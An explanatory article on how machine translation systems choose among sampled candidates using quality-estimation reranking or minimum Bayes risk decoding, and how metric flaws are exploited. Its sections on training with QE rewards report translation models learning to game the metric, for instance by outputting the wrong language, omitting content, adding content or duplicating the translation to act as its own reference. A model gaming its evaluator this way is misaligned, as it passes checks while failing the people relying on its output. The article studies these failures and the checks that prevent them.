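# Choosing translations by quality estimation or by agreement among samples, and how each choice can be exploited

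## Sampling many translations and keeping one

A modern machine translation model can produce many different translations of the same sentence. Many systems generate a set of candidates, called the candidate pool, score each one with a separate program, and return the one with the highest score. Researchers call this scoring and selection reranking. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top entries in recent translation contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking, either to produce their output or to build training data. The paper's experiments drew up to 512 candidates per sentence. The University of Amsterdam's entry to the 2026 contest, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), samples candidates in sequence and picks one by round-robin voting.

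The two most common ways to choose among sampled translations are quality-estimation (QE) reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. QE reranking scores each candidate with a model that takes only the source sentence and that candidate as input. MBR decoding compares each candidate with the other samples and keeps the one with the best average score. Both rely on automatic metrics of translation quality, which make mistakes.

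### How a translation model generates text

A translation model builds its output from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 32,000 entries. At each step the model takes the source sentence and the tokens so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source sentence *x* is the product of these step probabilities:

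P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_J | y₁, …, y_{J−1}, x)

The last token, y_J, is a special end-of-sentence token, so the model also gives a probability for stopping at any point. Together these numbers define a probability distribution over every possible string of tokens, including nonsense and the empty string. No program can list all the strings, because a 32,000-token vocabulary allows more translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). Large language models generate text in the same way (*Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, 2025), and the same decoding methods, which are ways of getting an output from the distribution, apply to them.

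Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial translations. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next token and keeps the best *k* results, stopping when the best one is complete. Greedy decoding is beam search with *k* = 1. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) gives 3 to 5 as typical beam widths (*k*). Both methods are deterministic, and the final candidates in a beam search tend to resemble one another.

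Plain sampling, called ancestral sampling, draws each next token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different translations. The temperature, τ, adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely.

Ancestral sampling has trouble with the long tail of improbable tokens. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, plotted the probabilities at one step of an English–German translation. The correct token came second, with 19.3%, so greedy decoding would have missed it. Only five tokens had a probability of 2% or more. The thousands of others were negligible one by one, but together they held 21.4%, which means that ancestral sampling would pick one of them about one time in five. Several methods cut off this tail:

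- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, whether the model's distribution at that step is sharp or flat.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share *p*. At one step in the same study, a share of 0.9 took in almost 400 tokens.
- Epsilon sampling drops every token whose probability is below a threshold ε. With ε = 0.02, five tokens would remain in the example above.

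Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes built pools of 1,024 candidates with each method and applied MBR decoding to them. In all four translation directions tested, professional translators found the fewest and least severe errors with epsilon sampling at ε = 0.02 and τ = 1. The threshold suits translation because the source sentence leaves few valid continuations at each step. In story writing, where many continuations are acceptable, the same threshold could remove good ones.

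### Why the most probable translation is often a poor one

The most probable translation, known as the mode of the distribution, seems a natural choice. Beam search is an approximate search for it. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search to find the mode itself. Because each added token lowers a translation's probability, the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

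They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. On BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its translations usable. Even when very short outputs were ruled out, exact search returned translations that were much too short.

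Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the search for the mode more than the model. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, which share the probability. Suppose that 1,000 good translations have a probability of 0.05% each and the empty string has 0.1%, twice that of any other output. The empty string is then the mode, yet half of all samples would be good translations and only one in a thousand would be empty. Real distributions look much like this. On English–German news text, 1,000 samples covered on average less than a tenth of the total probability, and for more than 40% of the sentences all 1,000 samples were different. When the empty string appeared at all, it appeared about once in 1,000 samples.

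A single random sample is still a bad choice. On English-to-German news, Eikema and Aziz's single samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another metric of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9. But when they drew 30 samples and used the human translation to pick the best, the score rose to 35.7. The pools therefore contained good translations, but a real system has no human translation to compare against and needs another way to recognise them.

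Those models are small by current standards, but the same pattern appears in translators built on large language models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that beam search still gives consistently better translations than one sample. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that beam search scored lower on a second metric than the best of only 10 samples, as picked by a QE model. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed how well a translation's probability tracked its quality. Training a model to give higher probability to translations that a QE model scored highly did change this, and beam search then matched the best of 100 samples. This removes the need for a large pool at translation time, but the translations still depend on a metric, which is now used in training.

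### Learned metrics

BLEU and METEOR are older metrics that score a translation mainly by how well its words match those of a human translation. They tend to give a correct translation a lower score if it uses different words. A learned metric is a neural model that outputs a quality score. Its developers usually start from a multilingual language model and fine-tune it on past translations that people have rated, until its scores come close to theirs. The learned metrics that come up most often in this field are COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. They improve as the underlying language models do. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built the 2025 version of MetricX on Google's open-weights model Gemma 3 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025).

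Learned metrics differ in what they take as input. Suppose the German source is "Ein Sicherheitsdienst überwacht das Ausgehverbot" and the human translation, called the reference, is "A security service monitors the curfew". A reference-based metric such as BLEURT compares a candidate translation with the reference. If the candidate has "area" instead of "curfew", the mismatch is between two English sentences. COMET takes the source as well as the candidate and the reference. A QE model takes only the source and the candidate, so it has to connect "Ausgehverbot" with "curfew" across languages.

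The evidence is mixed on whether this makes QE models much worse. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) used a QE version of MetricX that had the same design and training ratings as the original but took the source sentence in place of the reference. On an English–German test set, it agreed with human judgments about as well as BLEURT did. References are still useful, however. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie (2025) reports that reference-based baseline metrics beat large language models at scoring individual segments. Learned metrics of any kind are less dependable for languages with little training data, and Hirak and colleagues went back to a character-matching metric to compare 124 target languages.

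A system translating a new sentence has no reference translation. It can use a QE model, which needs no reference, or it can use a reference-based metric with another sampled translation in place of the reference. MBR decoding depends on this substitute, which is called a pseudo-reference.

### Human evaluation with MQM

Researchers use human judgments to check whether a metric has picked a good translation. The most trusted method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark the individual errors in a translation. Much later work follows the version in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators read each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of the whole document. They highlight up to five errors and give each one a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's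 score, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. The final score is the average over the raters and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst possible).

The translators in the epsilon-sampling study marked "area" as a major error in the candidate "A security guard keeps watch over the area" for the German sentence above. A major error adds 5 points. If a second rater marked the same error and also a minor one for "guard" in place of "service", that rater's total would be 6, and the segment's score would be the average of the two totals, 5.5.

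Freitag, Foster and colleagues applied the scheme to systems from the 2020 WMT contest. For English to German, the best human translation scored 0.75 and the best machine translation 2.02. One human translation that had come last of ten in the contest's own ratings ranked above every machine translation under MQM. Experts do not always agree, though. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English. This is better than simpler rating schemes achieve, but small differences in score may still be noise.

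A higher MQM score means a better translation in some papers and a worse one in others. Lower is better on the scale just described, but higher is better in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022), which reported 97.04 for the human English–German reference and 95.66 for beam search. That paper used weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors.

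### Exploits, blind spots and metric overfitting

A blind spot is a kind of error that barely changes a metric's score. If a metric gives almost the same score to "The train leaves at 6:15" and "The train leaves at 6:50", it has a blind spot for numbers.

An exploit is a candidate that a metric scores well above its real quality, so that selection favours it, whether or not anyone planned it. The "area" translation is an example. MBR decoding with BLEURT selected it from a pool produced by top-k sampling because it had the best average score, despite a major error. The makeup of the pool also mattered, because the model had given "area" a probability below 2% and epsilon sampling would have excluded that candidate.

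Metric overfitting is a rise in the score used for selection without a matching rise in real quality. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes observed it when they raised the temperature of epsilon sampling from 1 to 2 for English to German. The more varied pool let MBR decoding find translations with higher BLEURT scores, raising the average from 78.6 to 79.6. But the MQM error score also rose, from 1.04 to 1.26, meaning the translations got worse. They were still better than those of beam search, which scored 1.36, so overfitting cancelled only part of the gain from selection.

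A metric's mistakes matter more when a system uses it to choose translations than when researchers use it only to grade them. One overrated sentence hardly changes an average score, but an overrated candidate is likely to win when a system searches hundreds of candidates for the highest score. The same metric is then a poor judge of the result, and Finkelstein and colleagues warn against using it, or a closely related one, as an unbiased measure of quality. The WMT organisers raised the same concern in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), cautioning that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and that a human evaluation would replace it. In that evaluation, professional annotators marked error spans for most language pairs and used MQM for two (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the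 WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Human judges can catch overfitting afterwards, but they are too slow and expensive to choose among hundreds of candidates for every sentence, so a metric has to do it. The system's builder must decide whether the metric should score each candidate directly or measure how well the candidates agree, and this choice may affect how easily the metric can be exploited.

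## Reranking by a quality-estimation model alone

### The selection rule

For a source sentence x and a pool of N sampled candidates y₁, …, y_N, a QE model Q gives each candidate a score sᵢ = Q(x, yᵢ). QE reranking returns the candidate with the highest score:

y* = argmaxᵢ Q(x, yᵢ)

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, called this best-of-N selection and tested it with up to 1,024 candidates. The QE model runs once per candidate, so the computation needed for scoring grows in proportion to N. Their QE model had about 0.5 billion parameters and their translation models had 3 to 72 billion, so generating the candidates took most of the computation.

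Here is an invented example. The German source is "Das Paket hat unser Lager am 14. Mai verlassen", which says that a parcel left the warehouse on 14 May. The pool holds five candidates:

| Candidate | Text | QE score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The parcel left our warehouse on 14 May. | 0.84 |
| B | The package left our warehouse on 14 May. | 0.83 |
| C | The parcel went out from our warehouse on 14 May. | 0.81 |
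| D | The parcel left our warehouse on 15 May. | 0.82 |
| E | Our team is always happy to answer your questions. | 0.91 |

The system returns E, an exploit that is fluent but unrelated to the source. The scores are also insensitive to dates, since D has the wrong day and still ranks above C, which is correct.

Each candidate's score is independent of the rest of the pool. Three of the five candidates give the date as 14 May, but this does not affect the score of D or E. If the pool held 99 copies of A and one of E, the system would still return E.

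### How a QE model produces a score

Many reranking experiments use CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) as the QE model. It joins the candidate and the source into one sequence of tokens and passes it through an encoder, a neural network pretrained on text in many languages. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens in both sentences, so the vector for "May" in candidate A can reflect the presence of "Mai" in the source. Each of the encoder's 24 or more layers has its own set of vectors, and CometKiwi takes a weighted sum across the layers. It then keeps only the vector of a special token at the start of the sequence, which represents the whole pair, and a small two-layer network converts that vector into a single number.

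The developers first trained the model on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, each with a direct assessment, a rating of overall quality from 0 to 100. This stage included reference translations, and later training used only sources and candidates. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the human one. Some versions were also trained to label each word as OK or BAD. The team's contest entry averaged six such models and reached a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger versions raised the correlation by up to 0.10. The 2022 model is still in use because it is small. Chen and colleagues chose it for their 2026 experiments and left out MetricX, which would have needed too much compute to run on so many candidates.

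MetricX predicts an MQM error score, which researchers often negate so that higher is better. The 2024 version uses one 13-billion-parameter language model to score candidates with or without a reference. Its developers added artificial bad translations to the training data, including fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with missing or extra content, because the contest data contained too few examples like these.

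For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens before computing a score and added the names of the source and target languages to the input. On English–German data from 2024, its QE-only form matched human raters' judgments in 55.0% of comparisons between two translations of the same segment, with ties included. The figure was 52.6% for MetricX-24 without a reference and 55.7% for a MetricX-25 model with references. Even the newest scores are therefore often wrong about which of two translations is better.

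Another approach is to prompt a large language model to judge translations without references. Y. (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, notes that such judges have gained ground in recent WMT contests. Some list the errors they find and add up penalties, while others give a score directly. They can replace Q in the selection rule without other changes.

### Why the winning score overstates quality

A QE score is an estimate, so it can be written as quality plus error:

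sᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

Even if the quality-estimation model's errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's error will tend to be positive, because a candidate can rank first through high quality, a large positive error, or both.

The effect is clearest when all the candidates are equally good. Their scores then differ only in their errors, and the system returns the candidate with the largest error. If the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, all N of them fall below zσ with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error does. For N = 100, this probability is one half at z = 2.46, so the largest error exceeds 2.46σ half the time, and it averages about 2.51σ. If σ is 0.03 and the correct score for every candidate is 0.82, the winner will score about 0.895 on average but be no better than a candidate picked at random.

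The winner's average error grows slowly as the pool gets larger. It is 1.16σ for 5 candidates, 1.54σ for 10 and 3.24σ for 1,000, and it never exceeds σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates.

Real candidates differ in quality, which gives the QE model something to find. Let quality also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, independently of the errors. Write m_N for the multiples above, so that m₁₀₀ = 2.51. The winner's score then exceeds the pool's average by m_N √(τ² + σ²), and this excess has two parts:

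- expected gain in quality = m_N τ² / √(τ² + σ²)
- expected error = m_N σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The real and illusory parts both grow with N, so under these assumptions a larger pool gives better translations on average, though the real gain is smaller than the gain in score.

The errors within a pool are partly correlated, which makes the exaggeration smaller. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found that an empty translation gets different scores for different source sentences, so part of the score depends on the source alone. Any error in that part is the same for every candidate and cannot change which one wins. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's extra error with 100 equally good candidates is 1.25σ, compared with 2.51σ if the errors were independent.

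Rare, very large errors are more harmful. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is an exploit like E, with a higher score than any good translation. Reranking will select an exploit whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens about 1% of the time with 10 samples, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. A larger pool can therefore make the output worse, even if the QE model is accurate on almost every candidate. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the translation model produces and which bad outputs the QE model overrates.

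### Failures found by reranking

For languages with plenty of training data, choosing from more candidates mostly improves translations. Tan and colleagues generated translations with Qwen2.5 models, selected among them with CometKiwi, and graded the results with other metrics. For English to Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter model's MetricX error score fell from 3.10 with one sample to 2.52 with the best of 8 and 2.31 with the best of 1,024. Human ratings of English–Japanese output also improved.

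The gain at 1,024 candidates was about 1.4 times the gain at 8, whereas the normal model above predicts 2.3 times, so most of the benefit came from the first 8 candidates. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) reports a similar levelling off for whole documents translated by the model ALMA-7B. With a COMET-based QE model as the selector, the average score on a reference-based COMET metric rose from 74.8 with 2 candidates to 75.9 with 4, but only from 76.8 with 16 to 77.1 with 32.

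English to Icelandic went differently. As the pool grew, scores on chrF++, a metric that counts shared character sequences and words, fell substantially for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues traced the drop to outputs that mixed Icelandic with unrelated languages such as Chinese. They followed one sentence about the oversight of jails through pools of increasing size:

| Pool size | CometKiwi score of the winner | Winning text |
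|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 64 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 256 | 0.41 | Garbled Icelandic with a long Chinese passage |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | Almost entirely Chinese |

A score of 0.80 is about what CometKiwi gives the output of a good commercial system. The Chinese text probably scored this high because it conveys most of the source's meaning, but a reader who asked for Icelandic cannot use it. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the target language, so the model cannot check for this error.

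The Chinese text ranked first partly because the pool was weak. The garbled Icelandic candidates scored between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas good Icelandic translations would have scored close to the Chinese text.

For Icelandic, scores on the neural metrics that Tan and colleagues used for grading also rose steadily with pool size, even though these metrics used human reference translations. Only scores on the metrics that match words and characters fell, so a team that graded its system with neural metrics alone would have seen an improvement.

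### Failures found by controlled tests

Researchers can also look for a QE model's failures without using it to select translations, by having it score outputs they know are bad. Zouhar and colleagues did this with CometKiwi in four translation directions between English and German or Chinese. Real translations averaged about 0.79. Fluent sentences taken from unrelated texts averaged 0.33 to 0.45, and the same sentences with their words shuffled averaged 0.23 to 0.39.

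An empty output should always score 0, but the average CometKiwi score for empty outputs was about 0.32 for translation out of English, 0.54 for German to English and 0.47 for Chinese to English. CometKiwi's training data probably contained no empty outputs. In a wider test of eight directions, the empty output scored higher than the real translation for 25 of 12,861 segments. An empty candidate is less likely to be chosen in reranking, because it has to outscore every other candidate in the pool, which is likely only when the whole pool is poor.

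Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, ran a broader set of tests. Remedy-R is their own judge, a language model that writes an analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving a score. They compared it with older metrics on deliberately bad outputs. These are the average scores without a reference:

| Output | CometKiwi (0 to 100) | MetricX-24 (−25 to 0) | Remedy-R, 32 billion parameters (0 to 100) |
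|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 54.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 |
| Copy of the source | 52.2 | −11.4 | 1.3 |
| Fluent translation in the wrong language | 82.6 | −2.5 | 8.0 |
| Correct meaning in a mixture of languages | 78.8 | −7.8 | 43.8 |
| Unrelated sentence | 42.0 | −24.3 | 3.5 |

Translating into the wrong language is the most serious of these failures for both older metrics. Such a translation gets a MetricX score of −2.5, equivalent to half of one major error, although it is useless to the reader. A moderate score is reasonable for the mixed-language outputs because they preserve the meaning.

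A written analysis does not guarantee a sensible score. When scoring without a reference, the 7-billion-parameter version of Remedy-R gave copies of the source an average of 90.4, a far worse result than CometKiwi's. The 14-billion-parameter version gave them 28.1.

Unrelated sentences got low scores from all three metrics in the table, so candidate E's 0.91 is far from typical. But both sets of tests used ordinary sentences chosen at random, and a few unusual ones may score much higher. Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a translation model to maximise COMET produced "universal translations", sentences that score well whatever the source text is. COMET uses a reference translation, though, and CometKiwi, which does not, may have different weak points.

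Common translation errors usually lower a QE score. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) pairs correct translations between English and Greek with versions containing one error. CometKiwi gave the correct version a higher score in 94.5% of pairs. It did so in 99.3% of pairs with an omission and 98.7% with a hallucination, but in only 89.3% with an error in a pronoun or what it refers to, and 82.7% with an error in tense or aspect. Each pair contains only one bad translation, but a pool of several hundred candidates can contain many, and reranking fails if any of them scores highest.

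Length can also affect the choice between correct translations. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of long and short translations of the same passage. Two professional annotators had independently judged the translations in each pair equally good, so an unbiased metric would score the shorter one higher half the time. For translation into English, CometKiwi favored the shorter translation 60.4% of the time, and 75.7% when the source was Japanese. For translation out of English, its average was 50.4%. MetricX-24 favored the shorter translation 56.4% of the time out of English and 51.9% into English. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer translation higher in most cases. Over many sentences, a selector with such a bias would make a system's output shorter or longer without improving it.

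The same study found that QE scores fall as a text gets longer, even when it contains no errors. Adding four more correct segments to a one-segment passage lowered MetricX-24's score by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. This matters less for reranking than for a system that discards translations below a fixed score, because reranked candidates all translate the same source and all incur the penalty. The researchers traced the penalty to MetricX-24's training data, which contained few long translations without errors. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the problem.

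### Failures found by training

A QE score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The translation model generates several translations of a sentence, the QE model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

Training a translation model on quality-estimation scores is a much more powerful search than reranking. If a model produces a particular output with probability p, choosing the best of N samples returns that output with probability at most N × p. An output with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear among 1,000 samples. Training has no such limit, because each round can make high-scoring outputs more common in the next, so it can find exploits that reranking would almost never find.

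Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the most detailed account of such exploits. They trained translation models on text in 22 source languages, with eight attempts per sentence and MetricX-24 as the QE model. When the QE score was the only reward, the models learned several kinds of bad output. The paper illustrates four of them with an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese:

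- **Wrong language.** The output was a Korean translation. MetricX gave it −2.36.
- **No translation.** The output was an English paraphrase of the source, with a score of −3.08.
- **Over-translation.** The output was in Chinese but added that athletes could concentrate on training without worrying about safety. It had the best score of the four, −2.05.
- **Self-generated reference.** The output contained the same Chinese translation twice, with a score of −2.91.

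Each score is equivalent to two or three minor errors. The fourth exploit depends on how MetricX-24 handles references. The program joins the source, the candidate and any reference into one input, so a second copy of the translation can take the place of a reference, and MetricX then compares the translation with itself. In an early experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model added this second copy to every output, but 8-billion-parameter models did not.

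The wrong-language exploit was the most common in the larger model that Liu and colleagues analysed. Training on the QE score alone raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%. The average output also shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while the human translations averaged 62. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of missing content, but the comparison is uncertain because most of the shorter outputs were in a different language, and languages need different numbers of tokens for the same content.

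Some of these results seem to conflict with the controlled tests. Liu and colleagues report that a QE model can give a perfect score to an output that repeats the source, whereas MetricX-24 gave copied sources an average of −11.4 in the Remedy-R tests. Both can be true because an average can include some much higher scores, and training favors the outputs that score highest.

Reranking can also select some of the exploits that training finds. If 7.7% of samples are in the wrong language, a pool of 32 independent samples would contain at least one such output about 92% of the time. The actual figure would vary greatly between languages, since the 7.7% is an average over many of them. The Icelandic result confirms that reranking can select wrong-language outputs, but there is no published case of it selecting a duplicated translation.

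Other training experiments show that the outcome depends on the reward and the language. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a subtitle translator with their own scoring model, which distinguished strong translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy. The translator learned to add content that was not in the source. Its reward kept rising, but its GPT-4o ratings first approached those of the strong translations and then fell behind again. The scoring model had learned from the translator's original outputs and became unreliable as those outputs changed. The team addressed this by repeatedly retraining the scoring model on new outputs.

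Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, had better results with a reward that was half CometKiwi and half LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning across languages. They included LaBSE to guard against fluent translations that do not match the source. Scores on chrF++ improved in all 13 target languages. In Yoruba, however, the larger of their two models gained only 0.12 points on chrF++ and got slightly worse on a reference-based COMET metric. They suspect that the model had exploited the reward.

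Liu and colleagues also changed the reward to block the exploits they had found. A language-identification program checks each output, and any in the wrong language gets the worst possible score, −25. Every other output gets its QE score plus a word-alignment score from a separate model, which matches source words with words of similar meaning in the translation. Missing content leaves source words unmatched, and added content leaves translation words unmatched, so both lower the score.

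The language check alone did not stop the model from adding content to its translations, and the neural metric xCOMET did not penalize these additions. For translation out of the main test languages, the model's xCOMET score rose from 65.7 to 70.8, while its score on a version of BLEU fell from 15.7 to 12.4. Adding word alignment raised the BLEU score to 18.1 and left xCOMET nearly unchanged at 70.3. In both language pairs tested, human judges preferred the resulting translations more often than they preferred the original model's.

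A reranking system can use the same checks to remove candidates before it picks the highest-scoring one. Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring any output 0 if it is empty or in the wrong language. These two checks would have removed the Chinese text from the Icelandic pool, but not candidate E, which is in English and of normal length. Word alignment would probably catch E, since nothing in it corresponds to the parcel, the warehouse or the date. Candidate D is harder to catch because it has a counterpart for every word in the source, and its only error is a 15 in place of a 14.

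## Scoring each candidate against the other samples

QE reranking returned candidate E in the parcel example because it doesn't compare E with the other four candidates. MBR decoding compares every candidate with the others, using the samples as references. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the selected output as the one at the centre of the samples, where two outputs are close if the utility between them is high.

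### The rule from decision theory

In statistical decision theory, the best option under uncertainty is the one with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is its average benefit across all possible situations, weighted by the probability of each.

In translation, the uncertain part is the reference. Ten competent translators might write six different English versions of the sentence about the parcel, and any of them could be the one that a grader uses. Let u(y, r) be the score of candidate y against reference r, and let P_human(r | x) be the probability that a competent translator would write r for the source x. The best translation is then:

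y* = argmax_y Σ_r P_human(r | x) × u(y, r)

Older papers use a loss, such as 1 − u, instead of a utility, which leads to the same choice of translation. They call the expected loss the Bayes risk and choose the translation that minimises it, which gives the method its name.

The utility determines how much credit a near match gets. If u is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability of y. When the probabilities come from a translation model, the rule then returns that model's most probable translation, which is often a poor one. A utility that gives partial credit lets similar translations raise one another's scores, even if each is improbable.

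No program can compute the sum as written, because P_human is unknown and there are far too many possible references. MBR decoding makes two replacements. It uses the translation model's own distribution in place of the human one, and it uses an average over M sampled translations r₁, …, r_M, the pseudo-references, in place of the full sum:

y_MBR = argmaxᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, rⱼ)

The formula no longer includes probabilities because more likely translations appear more often among the samples and so already carry more weight. Most systems use the same samples as both candidates and references, so N candidates need about N² comparisons.

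The search also covers only the N candidates, which may not include the best possible output. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) describes a way around this limit for answers that a program can convert into a simple structure, such as a set. Suppose a language model is asked which oceans border the United States, and its three sampled answers are {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}. The set of all three oceans differs from each sample by one item, while any two samples differ by two, so the full set has a lower average error against the samples than any of them does. Sentences can't be averaged this way, so a translation system has to pick one that it has already generated.

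### The parcel example

These utilities for the five candidates are invented. They are symmetric, so A scores the same against B as B does against A. The averages leave out each candidate's score against itself.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The parcel left our warehouse on 14 May. | – | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.725 |
| B: The package left our warehouse on 14 May. | 0.90 | – | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.703 |
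| C: The parcel went out from our warehouse on 14 May. | 0.88 | 0.86 | – | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.695 |
| D: The parcel left our warehouse on 15 May. | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | – | 0.25 | 0.678 |
| E: Our team is always happy to answer your questions. | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.250 |

A's average is (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.87 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.725, the highest of the five, so the system returns A, a correct translation. E had the best QE score, 0.91, but has the lowest average because it resembles none of the others. D, which has the wrong date, averages less than 0.02 below C.

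Unlike a QE score, these averages depend on the rest of the pool. Without E, A's average would rise from 0.725 to 0.883, although A would be no better. The averages can rank the candidates for one sentence, but they are hard to compare between sentences.

### From word overlap to learned metrics

Speech recognition researchers had already used MBR decoding when Kumar and Byrne (2004) applied it to whole translations in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their candidates were the 1,000 most probable translations from a statistical system. They did not sample, so they weighted each comparison by the probability of the translation used as the reference. They called the selected output a "consensus translation".

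On a Chinese–English news test, a utility based on BLEU raised the BLEU score from 31.2 to 31.5, and one based on word errors cut the word error rate from 64.9% to 64.3%. A utility that compared grammatical structure cut structural errors from 69.0% to 68.0% but lowered BLEU to 30.7. Kumar and Byrne found that each utility usually did best on its own measure. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also means that any flaw in the utility can affect which translation is chosen.

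Later work on neural translation mostly took candidates from beam search until Eikema and Aziz proposed plain samples, which represent the whole distribution rather than only its most probable part. They tried pools of 30 samples with METEOR as the utility. On English-to-German news, MBR decoding scored 31.5 on METEOR, well above a single sample but below beam search. It beat beam search when translating from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and Sinhala (34.8 against 30.3), two languages with little training data.

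In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) increased the pool from 30 samples to 405, and scores kept rising on both the utility and BLEU, which was not used for selection. Beam search, by contrast, produces worse translations when the beam is very wide.

All these utilities mainly measured overlap in words or characters. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics, including BLEURT, with 1,000 samples per sentence. The choice of utility strongly affected the wording. English–German translations selected with BLEU were close to beam search's output, scoring 77 BLEU against it, while those selected with the newer of two BLEURT versions scored 40. An overlap metric favours the most common wording, which is most likely to match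 the other samples, but BLEURT does not. Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in the BLEURT selections than in beam search's output.

### What the two replacements assume

Using the model's distribution in place of the human one assumes that its samples resemble what competent translators would write. Eikema and Aziz checked this on sentences held out from training. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order. Beam search outputs matched less well and were usually too short.

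The assumption can fail when the model is weak. Freitag and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, a quarter the size of the original. MBR decoding had improved the larger model's BLEURT score by 7.4 points over beam search, but it improved the smaller model's by only 0.8. Professional translators rated the smaller model's MBR translations lower than its beam search translations.

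They then mixed the two models' pools to find out which role suffered more from the weaker model:

| Candidates from | Pseudo-references from | BLEURT score |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Larger model | 79.0 |
| Larger model | Smaller model | 76.2 |
| Smaller model | Larger model | 73.0 |
| Smaller model | Smaller model | 70.5 |

The weaker samples did more harm as candidates, because the output is chosen from the candidates, but they also made worse references. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) recommends using pseudo-references that represent a large part of the distribution and taking candidates only from its high-quality region.

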